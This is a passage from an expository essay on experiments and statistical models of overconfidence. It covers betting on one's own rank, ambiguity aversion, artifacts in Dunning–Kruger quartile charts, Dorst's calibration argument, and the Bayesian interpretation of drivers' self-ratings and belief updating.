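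The same markup weakens but doesn't remove the evidence for true overconfidence in the two Carnegie Mellon experiments. In the first, 22 of the 67 people who bet on reaching the top 30% succeeded. If betting implies a believed chance of at least 42% instead of 50%, a result that low would occur by luck about 7% of the time, rather than less than 1%. In the second, the average stated chance of 67.2% would correspond to an average belief of about 57%, which is still too high.

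### Betting on doing badly

If people enjoyed bets that depend on themselves, they should also enjoy betting that they had done badly. Benoît and colleagues tested this with 196 Amsterdam students who had just taken a quiz and did not know in advance that they might bet on a low rank. Some stated their chance of being in the top half, others their chance of being in the bottom half, and a third group faced a mixture of the two bets. The three averages were 66.2%, 67.9% and 66.7% when converted to chances of being in the top half, with no significant difference.

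Benoît and colleagues infer that people dislike winning money for a poor result about as much as they like winning it for a good one. They acknowledge that the results would look the same if nobody cared about control, so the inference rests on the first experiment. If it is right, a researcher can't cancel the distortion by asking half of the participants to bet on a low rank, because that half would understate their chance of a low rank by as much as the others overstate their chance of a high one.

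### Unknown odds

A bet on one's own rank has unknown odds, while a die roll has known ones. Many people avoid unknown odds, a preference called *ambiguity aversion*. Offered a prize for drawing a red chip, they choose a bag with five red and five blue chips over a bag of ten red and blue chips in an unknown mixture. If the prize is for a blue chip instead, they still choose the first bag. No single belief about the unknown mixture can make the first bag the better choice both times.

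Ambiguity aversion would make people look less confident than they are, whereas a liking for control would make them look more confident. Hoelzl and Rustichini recognized that ambiguity aversion might have led participants to vote for the die. But it doesn't by itself explain why they did so only when the test was difficult, because the odds on the easy test were also unknown.

An older finding by the psychologists Heath and Tversky, which Benoît and colleagues describe, fits the switch better. People in their experiments estimated the chance that their answer was right, then chose between betting on that answer and entering a random draw with the same chance of winning. They preferred to bet on their answers in subjects they knew well. If people accept unknown odds only where they feel competent, they will vote for an easy test and against a difficult one, whatever they think of their rank.

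More direct measurements give little support to ambiguity aversion as an explanation for these bets. Protte asked participants to choose between imaginary draws with known and unknown odds. Participants generally disliked unknown odds, but those who voted for the lottery disliked them no more than those who voted for the test, and few voters mentioned unknown odds as a reason. Owens and colleagues gave some participants more information about their partner, such as the partner's stated chance of success and earlier quiz score. If people had bet on themselves only because they knew less about the partner, this information should have lowered the average price of control, but it did not.

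Ambiguity aversion could still have lowered the answers in the experiment by Benoît, Dubra and Romagnoli. Both groups compared a quiz with unknown odds to an alternative with known odds, so a dislike of unknown odds would have lowered both averages. The students' real beliefs could therefore be higher than the 54.5% they stated on average when both options depended on skill.

### What an exaggeration costs

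People may also state a high chance because they enjoy thinking well of themselves or want others to think well of them. In an experiment by Ewers and Zimmermann that Benoît and colleagues cite, people judged whether they had done better than average on a quiz. Some entered their answer privately on a computer, and others also had to say it aloud in front of the group. Those who spoke rated themselves significantly higher.

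Such a wish need not be strong to distort probability matching, because the method makes exaggeration very cheap. Suppose a student thinks she has a 60% chance of finishing in the top half but states 90%. This costs her nothing unless the computer's number falls between 60 and 90, which happens 30% of the time. The number then averages 75, so she has exchanged a 75% chance of the prize for a 60% chance. Her overall chance of winning falls by 0.30 × 0.15, or 4.5 percentage points. With a $10 prize, that is 45 cents. In general, overstating by d costs

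(d² / 2) × prize

The table compares this with a single choice between a bet on oneself and a draw whose chance of winning is higher by the same number of points.

| Points of overstatement | Matching, $10 prize | Matching, 30% chance of €20 | One direct choice, $10 prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $0.05 | €0.03 | $1.00 |
| 20 | $0.20 | €0.12 | $2.00 |
| 30 | $0.45 | €0.27 | $3.00 |

The students in Amsterdam and Munich who exaggerated by ten points for the sake of control gave up about three cents each. Imaginary money gives people no financial reason to bet according to their beliefs, which may be why most of the original participants voted for a difficult test when no bonus was at stake.

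### Safeguards and their price

A designer who wants exaggeration to be expensive can offer participants one direct choice instead of asking them for an exact chance. However, a single choice shows only whether a belief is above or below one threshold. Several choices would locate the belief more precisely, but if the experimenter pays for only one of them at random, exaggerating in any one costs less on average. With three choices and a $10 prize, for example, giving up ten percentage points of the chance of winning in one of them would cost a participant about 33 cents on average, rather than the dollar it would cost with a single choice.

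Making both bets depend on skill removes most of the reward for choosing control, but it requires a second task and a longer explanation. It also fails for people who do badly on that task. Someone who reproduced only two strings would have a 20% chance of winning even with a ticket that always paid after a success, so Benoît and colleagues could not offer such people the same 30% chance and had to leave out 74 students, 12% of the total. The design does not address the wish to look able, which affects both groups equally.

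Private answers reduce that wish, but the experimenter usually still sees them. Telling people how others scored makes the odds less uncertain and guards against surprise at the difficulty of the quiz. It may also correct the misjudgment the researcher wants to measure, so the results will show how people judge themselves after learning how others did, rather than how they usually judge themselves.

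Questions that check whether participants understand the rules can remove some confused answers, but they can also lead participants to drop out. Five students did so at the page with those questions in the experiment with skill on both sides.

A larger prize is the simplest safeguard. Overstating by 30 points would cost 45 cents with a $10 prize and $4.50 with a $100 prize. But a student who thinks she has an even chance of being in the top half and reports it truthfully wins 62.5% of the time, so the expected payout for 74 such students would rise from about $460 to $4,600. The larger prize might also fail to reduce exaggeration. Benoît and colleagues did not vary the prize within either experiment, so their results can't show whether the liking for control grows with the amount at stake. If it grows in proportion, people will exaggerate by as many points for $100 as for $10.

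## Reading charts that group people by their actual score

Even when people report exactly what they believe, their answers can look accurate or badly distorted depending on how a researcher sorts them. In the normal model with equal variances for ability and noise, each person's best guess is half their signal. The table shows one such population sorted into quarters by true ability and then by self-estimate.

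| Quarter | Sorted by ability: average ability | Sorted by ability: average self-estimate | Sorted by self-estimate: average self-estimate | Sorted by self-estimate: average ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1.27 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Second | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Third | −0.32 | −0.16 | −0.23 | −0.23 |
| Bottom | −1.27 | −0.64 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

A researcher who groups people by ability will conclude that able people underrate themselves and weak people overrate themselves. Among the ablest quarter, noise averages zero, so their average signal is 1.27, the same as their average ability. Each person halves their signal to form a self-estimate, so the average self-estimate is 0.64. If the researcher instead groups people by self-estimate, there is no average error, because people with the same self-estimate have the same signal and their beliefs are calibrated, so their average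 ability equals the estimate.

The difference arises because people know their own self-estimates but don't know for certain which quarter of ability they are in. If a researcher sorts a large Bayesian population with a correct prior by something its members know, the average belief in each group will match the truth, but it may not match if the researcher sorts by something they don't know.

Sorting by ability can also make a real mistake look like accuracy. The table below compares the top quarters of three populations with the same abilities and signals. The Bayesians report their best guesses. The error-prone Bayesians form the same guesses but add random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 when they answer. The others report their raw signals without shrinkage.

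| What people report | Top quarter by ability: ability | Top quarter by ability: self-estimate | Top quarter by self-estimate: self-estimate | Top quarter by self-estimate: ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best guess | 1.27 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Best guess plus random error | 1.27 | 0.64 | 1.10 | 0.73 |
| Raw signal | 1.27 | 1.27 | 1.80 | 0.90 |

When a researcher groups people by ability, those who ignore the prior look perfectly accurate, even though they overstate their distance from average by a factor of two. In this setting, a chart by ability with no gaps between estimated and actual scores is a sign that people are ignoring the prior.

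### Random error in the answers

Psychologists ran into this problem in studies of probability judgments. Some averaged the probabilities people stated for events whose true probability was known, and found the answers too cautious. Others sorted answers by stated probability, counted how many were right, and found people too sure. In *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) reanalyzed three studies and got both results from the same data by changing the method of analysis.

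They explained this with a model in which each answer is a true judgment plus random error, as in the middle row of the table. In a Bayesian model, the noise is in the evidence, and a person's best guess already allows for it. In the model of Erev and colleagues, the error enters when a person turns a judgment into an answer, so the answer isn't adjusted for it. The answers then spread too widely, and people who give high answers turn out to be less able, on average, than they said. Noisy evidence alone never produces that second result if people are Bayesian and have a correct prior.

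Random error might therefore explain part of the gap at Carnegie Mellon, where 58% of the students who gave themselves at least an 80% chance of being in the top half were in it. It can't explain why the average stated chance was 67.2%, because errors that average zero don't change the average.

Harvey (1997) objected that people who attribute overconfidence to random error seem to use the word for something other than what psychologists had set out to explain. The objection has some force, since someone whose beliefs are calibrated but whose answers contain slips has made an error in reporting, not in judgment. Tests by Budescu, Wallsten and Au, cited by Dorst (2023) in *Being Rational and Being Wrong*, also suggest that such slips can't account for the miscalibration researchers observe.

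### Kruger and Dunning's quartile chart

The best-known chart of this kind comes from a 1999 paper by Justin Kruger and David Dunning, separate from Kruger's study of juggling and driving. As Magnus and Peresetsky describe in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect* (2022), Cornell psychology students took tests of humor, logical reasoning and English grammar, then assessed their own performance. Kruger and Dunning split them into four groups by test score and plotted each group's average self-assessment against its average result.

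McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022) report in *Skill and self-knowledge* that the bottom quarter on the logic test scored around the 12th percentile but placed themselves, on average, at the 68th. The top quarter placed themselves too low, though by less. This pattern is widely known as the Dunning–Kruger effect. Kruger and Dunning argued that the skills needed to do something well are often "the very same skills necessary to evaluate competence in that domain". Someone who doesn't know the rules of grammar will write bad sentences and also fail to notice that they are bad. McIntosh and colleagues call this explanation the *dual-burden account*.

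Perfect reasoners would also show some of this pattern. If the Bayesians in the equal-variance model report the average of their possible percentiles, people in the four quarters, from lowest to highest, place themselves on average at about the 32nd, 45th, 55th and 68th percentiles. Their true averages are 12.5, 37.5, 62.5 and 87.5, so the lowest quarter's estimates are about 20 points too high and the highest quarter's about 20 points too low.

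But noise alone can't explain why the bottom quarter put themselves at the 68th percentile. With a correct prior, the average estimate over everyone must be 50. As long as abler people tend to get better news about their ability, the bottom quarter can't average more than 50, however noisy the evidence. A higher figure needs another cause, such as an optimistic prior or a test that was easier for everyone than people expected. The students could also have reported medians, which can rationally average as high as 75. Benoît and colleagues therefore argue that the students' self-rankings could have been perfectly rational.

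### Luck, optimism and the ends of the scale

Most critics of Kruger and Dunning have argued from statistics rather than from Bayes' rule. Test scores depend partly on luck, and Kruger and Dunning used the same score to group people and to measure their errors. Suppose everyone knows their own ability exactly and reports it, but luck adds noise to the test with half the standard deviation of ability. Measured in standard deviations of ability above the mean, the top quarter by score then averages 1.42 on the test and 1.14 in ability. People in this group seem to underrate themselves by 0.28, although they all reported their ability correctly. The bottom quarter, which has had more than its share of bad luck, seems to overrate itself by the same amount.

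In 2002, Krueger and Mueller based their objection on regression of this kind and the better-than-average effect. If self-assessments follow scores only loosely, they will cluster around a typical value. If most people also rate themselves above average, that value will be far above the scores of the weakest performers and close to those of the strongest. This explanation doesn't depend on people's insight into their own mistakes. Ackerman and colleagues got a similar chart from simulated data, using two random variables with a correlation of 0.19. Burson and colleagues later called the combination of regression and the better-than-average effect the *noise-plus-bias* account.

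Magnus and Peresetsky propose that the ends of the scale produce the pattern. A student who usually scores 95 out of 100 has little room to guess too high and a lot of room to guess too low, and the opposite holds for a student near zero. They had 665 economics students in Moscow predict their total mark in a two-part statistics exam after finishing the first part. Students whose predictions were within three marks of their actual total received a bonus mark. The average prediction was 38.6 and the average mark was 39.8, so the students were not optimistic overall. Magnus and Peresetsky modeled each prediction as the true mark plus random error, kept between 0 and 100 by slightly blurred limits, and concluded that the effect is a statistical artifact.

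The limits probably matter for students with marks near zero, but they can hardly explain why strong students predict cautiously. The error in the main estimate has a standard deviation of 12.7 marks, which would push a student who deserves 70 past the ceiling less than 1% of the time. Magnus and Peresetsky found a version that follows the strong students' predictions closely, but its error needs a standard deviation of 29.6 marks, while the actual gaps between predictions and marks had a standard deviation of 13. A pull toward a typical mark, which their model leaves out, would lower strong students' predictions even without a ceiling.

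### Measuring skill and insight on separate puzzles

McIntosh and colleagues removed the effect of luck by measuring skill twice. In Edinburgh, 151 students and graduates solved 48 visual reasoning puzzles, each with two possible answers, and then another 90. The researchers used the first set only to rank people by skill. After each puzzle in the second set, participants rated their confidence in the answer from 1 to 4. At the end, they estimated their score and their rank among a hundred Edinburgh students.

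Less skilled people still overrated their rank more. The correlation between skill on the first set and error on the second was −0.57, so luck in the scores can't fully explain this. McIntosh and colleagues then used the confidence ratings to test whether a lack of insight was responsible. They measured *metacognitive sensitivity*, which is how well a person's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones, and *metacognitive efficiency*, which is that sensitivity as a proportion of the maximum their performance would allow.

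Poor performers had lower sensitivity (sensitivity correlated with performance at 0.66), but their efficiency was no worse than anyone else's. They were also less confident than good performers. Someone who has no idea which answer is right can't know whether they chose correctly, so they can have poor information about their performance without being bad at judging it.

A statistical breakdown of the errors in rank supported the same conclusion. Performance accounted for an effect of −0.69 and the measures of insight for +0.15, for a total of −0.54. McIntosh and colleagues concluded that the dual-burden account is wrong.

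That conclusion is stronger than the breakdown supports. The error is the self-estimate minus the performance, so performance was bound to account for most of it. The breakdown also assumes that poorer insight moves everyone's error in the same direction. If people with poor information rely on their prior, poor insight raises the self-estimates of weak performers and lowers those of strong ones, and a single straight-line effect can't represent both. The finding that weak performers use their information as well as others do doesn't depend on the breakdown and is better evidence against a special defect in self-judgment.

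The results also show that the unskilled do not always misjudge themselves most. Participants placed themselves at the 58th percentile on average, which is too high, and the lowest scorers made the largest errors in rank. But on a scale where 0 meant pure guessing and 100 a perfect result, participants guessed an average score of 62 when the true average was 78, and the highest scorers made the largest errors in score. The noise-plus-bias account predicts this reversal, because the guesses bunch around a value that was too high for rank and too low for score.

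### Replies from Dunning and others

Kruger and Dunning answered the first critics in 2002 by reanalyzing their data, and argued that regression did not adequately explain the results. Dunning, Kruger and others later ran studies in everyday settings and corrected for measurement error in the scores. They compared their explanation with regression and task difficulty, and again preferred their own. Other researchers suggested that the unusual pool of students at elite universities had caused the effect. Schlösser and colleagues replied that this argument's statistical assumptions didn't fit the original data.

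Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021), in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*, accept these replies as far as luck in the scores is concerned. But they point out that another kind of regression occurs in people's judgments when they combine evidence with prior beliefs. Correcting the scores for measurement error does not remove it.

Jansen and colleagues built two Bayesian models to see whether this second kind was enough. In both, a person starts with a belief about their ability and updates it after judging, sometimes wrongly, whether each answer was right. In one model everyone misjudges their answers equally often, and in the other, low scorers do so more often. The models predict almost the same quartile chart and differ mainly at the extremes, so the researchers needed many more people than Kruger and Dunning had tested. They gave online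 workers the original questions, or the closest versions they could obtain; 3,515 people took the grammar test and 3,543 took the logic test.

| | Grammar | Logic |
|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 20 | 10.2 | 9.5 |
| Average estimate of own score | 12.5 | 10.9 |
| Chance of misjudging an answer, same for everyone | 40% | 45% |
| Chance of misjudging an answer, if it depends on score | 45% at zero, 35% at full marks | 50% at zero, 35% at full marks |
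| Reduction in squared error from letting it depend on score | 1.0% | 1.6% |

In both studies, statistical tests clearly favored the model in which low scorers are worse at judging their own answers, and Jansen and colleagues take this as support for Kruger and Dunning. But the last row of the table shows that a model in which everyone judges their answers equally badly explains nearly as much.

The winning model is also Bayesian. Its low scorers have poorer evidence about their answers, allow for that, and rely more on what they believed before the test. They overrate themselves, but they make no error of reasoning beyond whatever is wrong with their prior beliefs, which Jansen and colleagues deliberately did not assess. Jansen's team and the Edinburgh team agree more on the facts than their conclusions suggest, since both found that weak performers are less able to tell their right answers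 from their wrong ones. They disagree about whether to call this a metacognitive deficit and how much of the chart it explains.

### Tests that look for a bend

Other researchers have replaced the quartile chart with two tests that Gignac and Zajenkowski proposed. One checks whether self-estimates scatter more widely among low scorers. The other checks whether the line relating self-estimates to scores is flatter at the low end. In the normal model the line is straight and the scatter is the same everywhere, so ordinary noise produces neither pattern, however much it flattens the line.

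*Less-Intelligent and Unaware?* (Hofer, Mraulak and colleagues, 2022) used these tests and found little support for the effect. Its 281 participants, mostly university students, estimated their own intelligence and then took intelligence tests. The quartile method showed the effect for general, verbal and spatial intelligence, but the new tests gave it some support only for verbal intelligence. In *No strong support for a Dunning–Kruger effect in creativity* (Lebuda, Hofer and colleagues, 2024), 425 people in one study and 317 in another thought of creative uses for objects such as a brick. The quartile method showed the effect every time, even though the participants mostly placed themselves slightly too low on average. The new tests did not support it consistently.

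These studies were too small to contradict the larger one. The bend that Jansen and colleagues found explains only 1% to 1.6% of the variation that a straight line leaves unexplained. A study of 300 people would detect a bend that slight only about half the time.

*Overconfidence in ability to discern cancer misinformation* is a recent paper that still uses this chart. People in the lowest quarter placed themselves at the 60th percentile on average, about the same as the two quarters above them, which the paper describes as a classic Dunning–Kruger pattern. But the median participant underestimated their own score by one answer. Moore and Healy's model predicts both overplacement and underestimation when a test is easier than people expected, so the chart alone is weak evidence that the lowest quarter lacked insight.

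*Reduced Susceptibility to the Dunning–Kruger Effect in Autistic Employees* offers a new argument for the original account. Autistic participants judged their performance on a reasoning task more accurately than other participants did, and the paper argues that a statistical artifact would have produced equal errors in both groups. That follows only if both groups had equally noisy evidence about themselves and equally optimistic priors. If autistic participants had better evidence or a more modest prior, regression would distort their self-estimates less. The comparison shows a real difference between the groups but doesn't identify its source.

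### Practice scores and stated chances

The comparison is cleaner in the second Carnegie Mellon experiment, because luck on the five practice questions did not affect who finished in the top half of the main quiz. The table groups the seven lowest scorers together.

| Practice score | Students | Average stated chance of top half | Finished in top half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 7 | 43% | 14% |
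| 3 | 14 | 68% | 36% |
| 4 | 22 | 69% | 41% |
| 5 | 31 | 71% | 71% |

The students with a perfect practice score were exactly right on average about their chances of success. The 36 who scored three or four gave themselves nearly the same chance, about 69%, but only 14 (39%) succeeded. If their stated chances had been accurate, about 25 would have succeeded, and the shortfall of 11 is almost four standard errors. Benoît and colleagues conclude that these students were "relatively unskilled, and unaware of it". They count this as support for Kruger and Dunning's conclusion, though they criticize the original design.

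If the students knew their practice scores and how others usually did, the average chance they stated in each row of the table should match the share who finished in the top half. In the middle rows it doesn't. But a student may not notice that one of her five answers is wrong. Students who scored three, four and five would then have had similar evidence and could reasonably state similar chances. Those chances would still be too high, since these 67 students gave themselves an average chance of 70% and 54% of them finished in the top half.

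The remaining 16 points could come from true overconfidence, exaggeration, or surprise at how easy the questions were for everyone. "Unskilled" is a strong word for the 36 students in the middle rows, since 22 of them had an average practice score.

### When being wrong is evidence of irrationality

Dorst asks more generally when a mismatch between confidence and accuracy shows that someone has reasoned badly. Suppose Calvin takes a geography test, and only 60% of the answers he was 80% sure of are right. Psychologists usually infer that he was overconfident, meaning surer than his evidence justified. But they have measured only how often he was right, and must assume that this reflects how sure his evidence entitled him to be.

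Dorst shows that the substitution works under two conditions. The first, *deference*, is that if the researcher learned that Calvin's evidence justified an average confidence of 80% in these answers, she should be 80% confident in each of them. The second, *independence*, is that once she knows that average, learning whether some of the answers are right should not change her confidence in the others.

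In a numerical example, Calvin has 50 answers he is 80% sure of, and the researcher initially considers every whole percentage from 60 to 99 equally likely to be the justified confidence level. She counts him as substantially overconfident if that level is below 75%, which she gives a 37.5% chance before seeing any results. If she then learns that 70% of the answers were right, and both conditions hold, the chance rises to 78%. But if she has also learned something about the test that should make her expect accuracy ten points below the justified confidence, the same result lowers the chance to 22%, because she would expect even a rational Calvin to get only about 70% right.

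Deference fails when the researcher knows something relevant that the person didn't. A student whose teacher gave her an outdated textbook will be wrong about many things without having reasoned badly, and a researcher who knows about the textbook shouldn't trust her answers. Independence fails when the answers are all right or all wrong together. Dorst imagines an urn with 60 double-headed coins and 40 double-tailed ones. Someone draws a coin and tosses it ten times. It is rational to be 60% sure that each toss will land heads, but either all ten will or none will.

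A researcher who sorts people by score no longer defers to their self-ratings, because she knows the results and they didn't when they rated themselves. Rational people should look overconfident in a group chosen for its wrong answers and underconfident in a group chosen for its right ones. Dorst extends this to whole tests. People also couldn't have known that their overall score would be low, so rational people should look overconfident on a test that turns out unexpectedly hard. He thinks this supports rational models of the Dunning–Kruger effect.

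He illustrates the distortion with an imaginary woman, Bianca, who can read the exact bias of any coin, with biases spread evenly from 50% to 100%. She guesses how each coin will land and states its bias as her confidence. Over all simulated tests she is perfectly calibrated. On tests where 60% of her guesses are right, her confidence averages 72.7%, and on tests where 90% are right, it averages 77%. Her confidence rises a little with her score because some batches of coins are easier to predict than others, but she can't foresee luck.

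Dorst therefore proposes that researchers simulate how rational people would do on a given test and compare real people with the simulation instead of with perfect calibration. He tried this with 200 Americans, who each saw 20 random pairs of large US cities and judged which city in each pair had more people.

| Questions | Average confidence | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| All | 79.8% | 68.0% |
| Easy (more than 75% of answers right) | 84.7% | 92.1% |
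| Hard (less than 75% right) | 75.1% | 45.2% |

Simulated perfect reasoners showed the same reversal between hard and easy questions, though to a smaller degree than the participants. Adding large random errors to the simulated answers brought them close to the participants' answers. But that simulation treated the questions as independent, and only 183 of its 8 million runs produced a share of right answers as low as 51.5%, while participants got 45.2% of the hard questions right. Someone with a misleading picture of American cities will get many pairs wrong at once. So Dorst let the quality of the evidence vary from test to test, and simulated reasoners without the random errors then fitted the data well.

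He chose this last simulation after seeing the results, and advises readers to discount it for that reason. He also picked the amount of variation for illustration, without measuring it. A researcher who can assume as much misleading evidence as needed to fit the data can make almost any degree of miscalibration look rational. The fit could count as evidence that people are rational only if researchers had a separate estimate of how misleading people's evidence about cities is.

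## Judging whether noise is the real cause, and whether it matters

The doubt about Dorst's simulation also applies to self-ratings, which can be rationalizable even if nobody received the signals that would justify them. To judge whether noise caused the ratings, we have to ask whether people could plausibly have had such signals and whether they respond to evidence as the explanation requires.

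### The evidence drivers would need

Evidence as ordinary as a single pass-or-fail test can lead most people to place themselves above the median, but drivers take this kind of test every year. In the earlier example, drivers' chances of a clean year ranged evenly from 76% to 100%, and 88% placed themselves in the better half after one year. Only 56% would still have a clean record after five years, and only 36% after ten. Everyone else would lean toward the worse half, though only barely for drivers with one accident in ten years, who would put their chance of being in the better half at 49.6%.

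The effect lasts longer if accidents are rarer. If drivers' yearly chances of avoiding an accident range from 98% to 100%, 91% of drivers still have a clean record after ten years, but each of them is only 52.5% sure of being in the safer half. That belief is too weak to justify claiming to be among the safest 30%, as 82.5% of Svenson's American drivers did.

Drivers also know about their near-accidents, reflexes and eyesight, and a single pass or fail can't represent all of this. Benoît and Dubra therefore propose that in a reasonable set of many signals, more able people should be more likely to get better ones. The examiner's lettered cards broke this rule.

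The rule excludes some answers that the limit of twice the true share allows. Suppose people report medians, nearly half of a population claims the top quarter, and nearly everyone else claims the upper-middle quarter, just below it. Those who claim the top quarter must be at least 50% sure they belong there, so at least half of their group must come from the top quarter. That is almost everyone in the top quarter. Those who claim the upper-middle quarter must be at least 50% sure that they rank at least that high. Because almost all of the top quarter is in the first group, the second group must contain almost everyone from the upper-middle quarter. The rest of the first group must then come almost entirely from the bottom half. About half of the people in the bottom half would therefore get the best news about their ability, while almost no one in the abler upper-middle quarter would get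 it.

Benoît and Dubra show that evidence of the permitted kind could produce a milder version, in which an eighth of people place themselves in each of the two lower quarters and three-eighths in each of the two upper ones. The table shows their example for 160 people, forty from each quarter.

| Evidence | Bottom quarter | Lower-middle | Upper-middle | Top quarter | Total | Quarter they claim |
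|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 15 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 20 | Bottom |
| Poor | 5 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 20 | Lower-middle |
| Good | 10 | 10 | 30 | 10 | 60 | Upper-middle |
| Best | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 | 60 | Top |

In every row, the quarter people place themselves in is a median of their belief, though only barely in the last row. Three-quarters of these people place themselves in the top half.

This evidence is still odd, because people in the upper-middle quarter are three times as likely as people in the bottom quarter to get good news, but no more likely to get the best news. The example therefore fails a stricter standard, the monotone likelihood ratio property, which requires better news to favor the abler of any two people at least as strongly as worse news does. Benoît and Dubra reply that better news still makes people think better of themselves, and that this was their only reason for wanting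 the property.

The rule also depends on people reporting medians. If they report where their mean ability would rank, the rule can't exclude any set of answers in which every band gets at least a few. Benoît and Dubra raise the possibility that Svenson's Swedish drivers, whose answers were within every limit, could have reached those answers only through unreasonable signals. They find the idea intriguing but don't see an obvious way to argue for it.

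### Do drivers respond to evidence about themselves?

The better-than-average effect is weaker for traits that are easy to measure, as the noise explanation predicts, but people's private definitions of a skill could also cause this. Roy and Liersch's work on driving supports the second explanation. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *When It Comes To Driving, Most People Think Their Skills are Above Average*, they gave participants the National Safety Council's definitions of good driving. Participants still preferred their own definitions and rated themselves higher than others did. The gap disappeared only when the researchers explicitly told them to use the expert guidelines. That instruction gave them no new information about their own driving, so a gap caused only by noisy evidence should have remained.

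Accidents offer a sharper test, because drivers who have just had one should become much less confident in their driving. The drivers Preston and Harris interviewed in hospital did not seem to have lost confidence, but Benoît and Dubra suspect that they hid their doubts for legal reasons. If so, the survey does not test the prediction. Drivers should also lose less confidence after an accident that was really someone else's fault.

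Two other studies of drivers, conducted outside hospitals, don't support the noise explanation either. *Confidence in, and self-rating of, driving ability among older drivers* reports no relationship between confidence and adverse driving events or driving performance, even though older drivers have had decades to learn from such events. In *Self-preserving assessments of skill?*, a driving instructor assessed more than a hundred drivers who had earlier rated themselves. The drivers' self-assessments were unrelated to their actual ability, but were related to the instructor's comments and to their own earlier ratings.

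The instructor study is hard to reconcile with a Bayesian account. Among Bayesian drivers, those who rate themselves higher must be better on average, however noisy their evidence is. If their evidence is unrelated to ability, they should all give the same rating. Self-ratings that vary between drivers but are unrelated to skill are therefore a sign of error, provided that the instructor and the drivers were judging the same thing. A driver who values smooth handling may have rated a different skill from the one the instructor assessed.

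### Making people less sure of their answers

Amelio (2022), in *Cognitive Uncertainty and Overconfidence*, varied how sure people were of their judgments and measured how highly they then placed themselves. The 224 online participants each solved six problems about two urns with different mixtures of blue and red balls. A computer picked one urn, with odds the participants knew, and showed them one or two balls from it. They estimated the chance that it was the first urn, guessed their rank on a scale from 1 to 100, and said how unsure they were of their answer. Then they saw another participant's answer and estimated the chance that their own was better.

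In the last three problems, participants learned only the possible numbers of blue balls and how likely each was. The correct answers stayed the same, but participants' stated uncertainty rose by 17% on average. Their stated chance of having beaten the other participant fell by 10.6 percentage points, and they placed themselves about four ranks lower. Overplacement also fell, by 3.7 points on a measure that combined how often people misplaced themselves with how sure they were of it.

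Amelio's model explains why doubt would have this effect. In the model, a person's belief about the correct answer is a normal distribution centered on her own answer. Suppose another participant's answer is 10 points away from hers. Hers is closer to the truth if the truth lies on her side of the midpoint, which is 5 points from her answer. If her belief has a standard deviation of 5, she gives this an 84% chance. If the standard deviation is 10, she gives it only a 69% chance.

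The other participant, reasoning in the same way, would also be 84% sure, and they can't both be right. A Bayesian would ask why someone with equally good judgment had given a different answer, move halfway toward it, and put her chance at 50%. In this model, overplacement comes from giving too little weight to the other person's answer, and doubt reduces overplacement.

Two features of the design weaken the result. Participants knew that the other participant's answer always came from the simpler version of the problem, so they had good reason to place themselves lower on the complicated version. The complicated problems also always came last. Stated uncertainty accounts for only a small part of the drop, which shrinks from 10.6 points to 9.1 when Amelio allows for it.

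The experiment shows that people who doubt an answer rank it lower, as reasonable people should. But the better-than-average effect depends on doubt about one's general ability rather than about a single answer, so the experiment doesn't show that noise produces the effect.

### Misreading the strength of evidence

Even people who respond to evidence may respond by the wrong amount. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, showed 500 people a card from one of two decks, each equally likely. One deck was mostly spades, and the other had the same share of diamonds. If 60% of the cards in the first deck were spades, someone who saw a spade should have been 60% sure it came from that deck. The share of spades in that deck ranged from just above 50% to about 95% across the experiment.

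Nearly everyone moved their belief in the right direction, but their beliefs varied too little with the strength of the evidence. They treated very weak evidence as more than twice as strong as it was, and very strong evidence as about two-thirds as strong. The switch came at about 64%. If S is the true strength of the evidence, measured as the logarithm of the odds it justifies, the average perceived strength was close to

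0.88 × S^0.76

Augenblick and colleagues explain this by supposing that people know which way the evidence points but have only a rough idea of its strength, so their estimates of its strength shift toward a middle value. They found the same pattern when the decks were not equally likely, when 500 basketball fans predicted the results of games, and in betting and stock option prices.

If people in the normal model misread evidence about themselves by the same formula, their stated chances of being above the median would have the standard deviations (in percentage points) shown in the table.

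| Standard deviation of noise | Bayesian | Misreading the strength |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | 25 |
| 2 | 18 | 16 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 |
| 8 | 5 | 6 |

The answers of people with reasonably good evidence would bunch together more than those of Bayesians. With noise of 1, about 7% would be at least 90% sure which half they are in, compared with 20% of Bayesians. A researcher who saw only the answers could mistake these people for Bayesians with noisier evidence. Their answers would spread too widely only if their evidence were almost worthless.

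Comparing people's predictions with their results could reveal the mistake, because people who said 75% would be right about 80% of the time. The most confident students at Carnegie Mellon erred in the other direction, succeeding less often than they expected. The students must have made some other mistake, or misread evidence about themselves differently from evidence about cards.

Misreading has a different effect when the evidence is lopsided. Common news is weak evidence, so people make too much of it, and rare news is strong evidence, so they make too little of it. Drivers with an 88% chance of a clean year, for example, would make too much of a clean year and too little of a bad one.

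| Record after one year | Share of drivers | Bayesian chance of being in the better half | Chance after misreading the strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| No accident | 88% | 53.4% | 54.8% |
| Accident | 12% | 25.0% | 28.0% |
| Average | | 50.0% | 51.6% |

Both mistakes raise people's opinion of their driving. The average is above 50%, so some of the apparent overconfidence is now true overconfidence. On a hard task that most people fail, the same mistakes would push the average below 50%. The effect is modest. Augenblick and colleagues also estimated the formula for lopsided pairs of decks and found perceptions even less sensitive to strength. With those estimates, the drivers' average would be about 53.5%, still far short of the 67.2% at Carnegie Mellon.

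People may also cling to what they already believe. In *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating*, Chan, Charness and colleagues (2025) showed students a grid of 100 black and white squares, either for a quarter of a second or for up to thirty seconds. The computer then picked a square at random, and a test that was right 60% or 80% of the time reported its color. By Bayes' rule, someone who thinks that about 70 squares are white should react to the test the same way whether that is a rough impression or an exact count. But after the longer viewings, students were surer of their starting belief and changed it less. All the students did the short viewings first, so practice could explain part of this. If the result carries over to driving, someone who has long been sure they drive well would learn too little from an accident.

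### Entering a market

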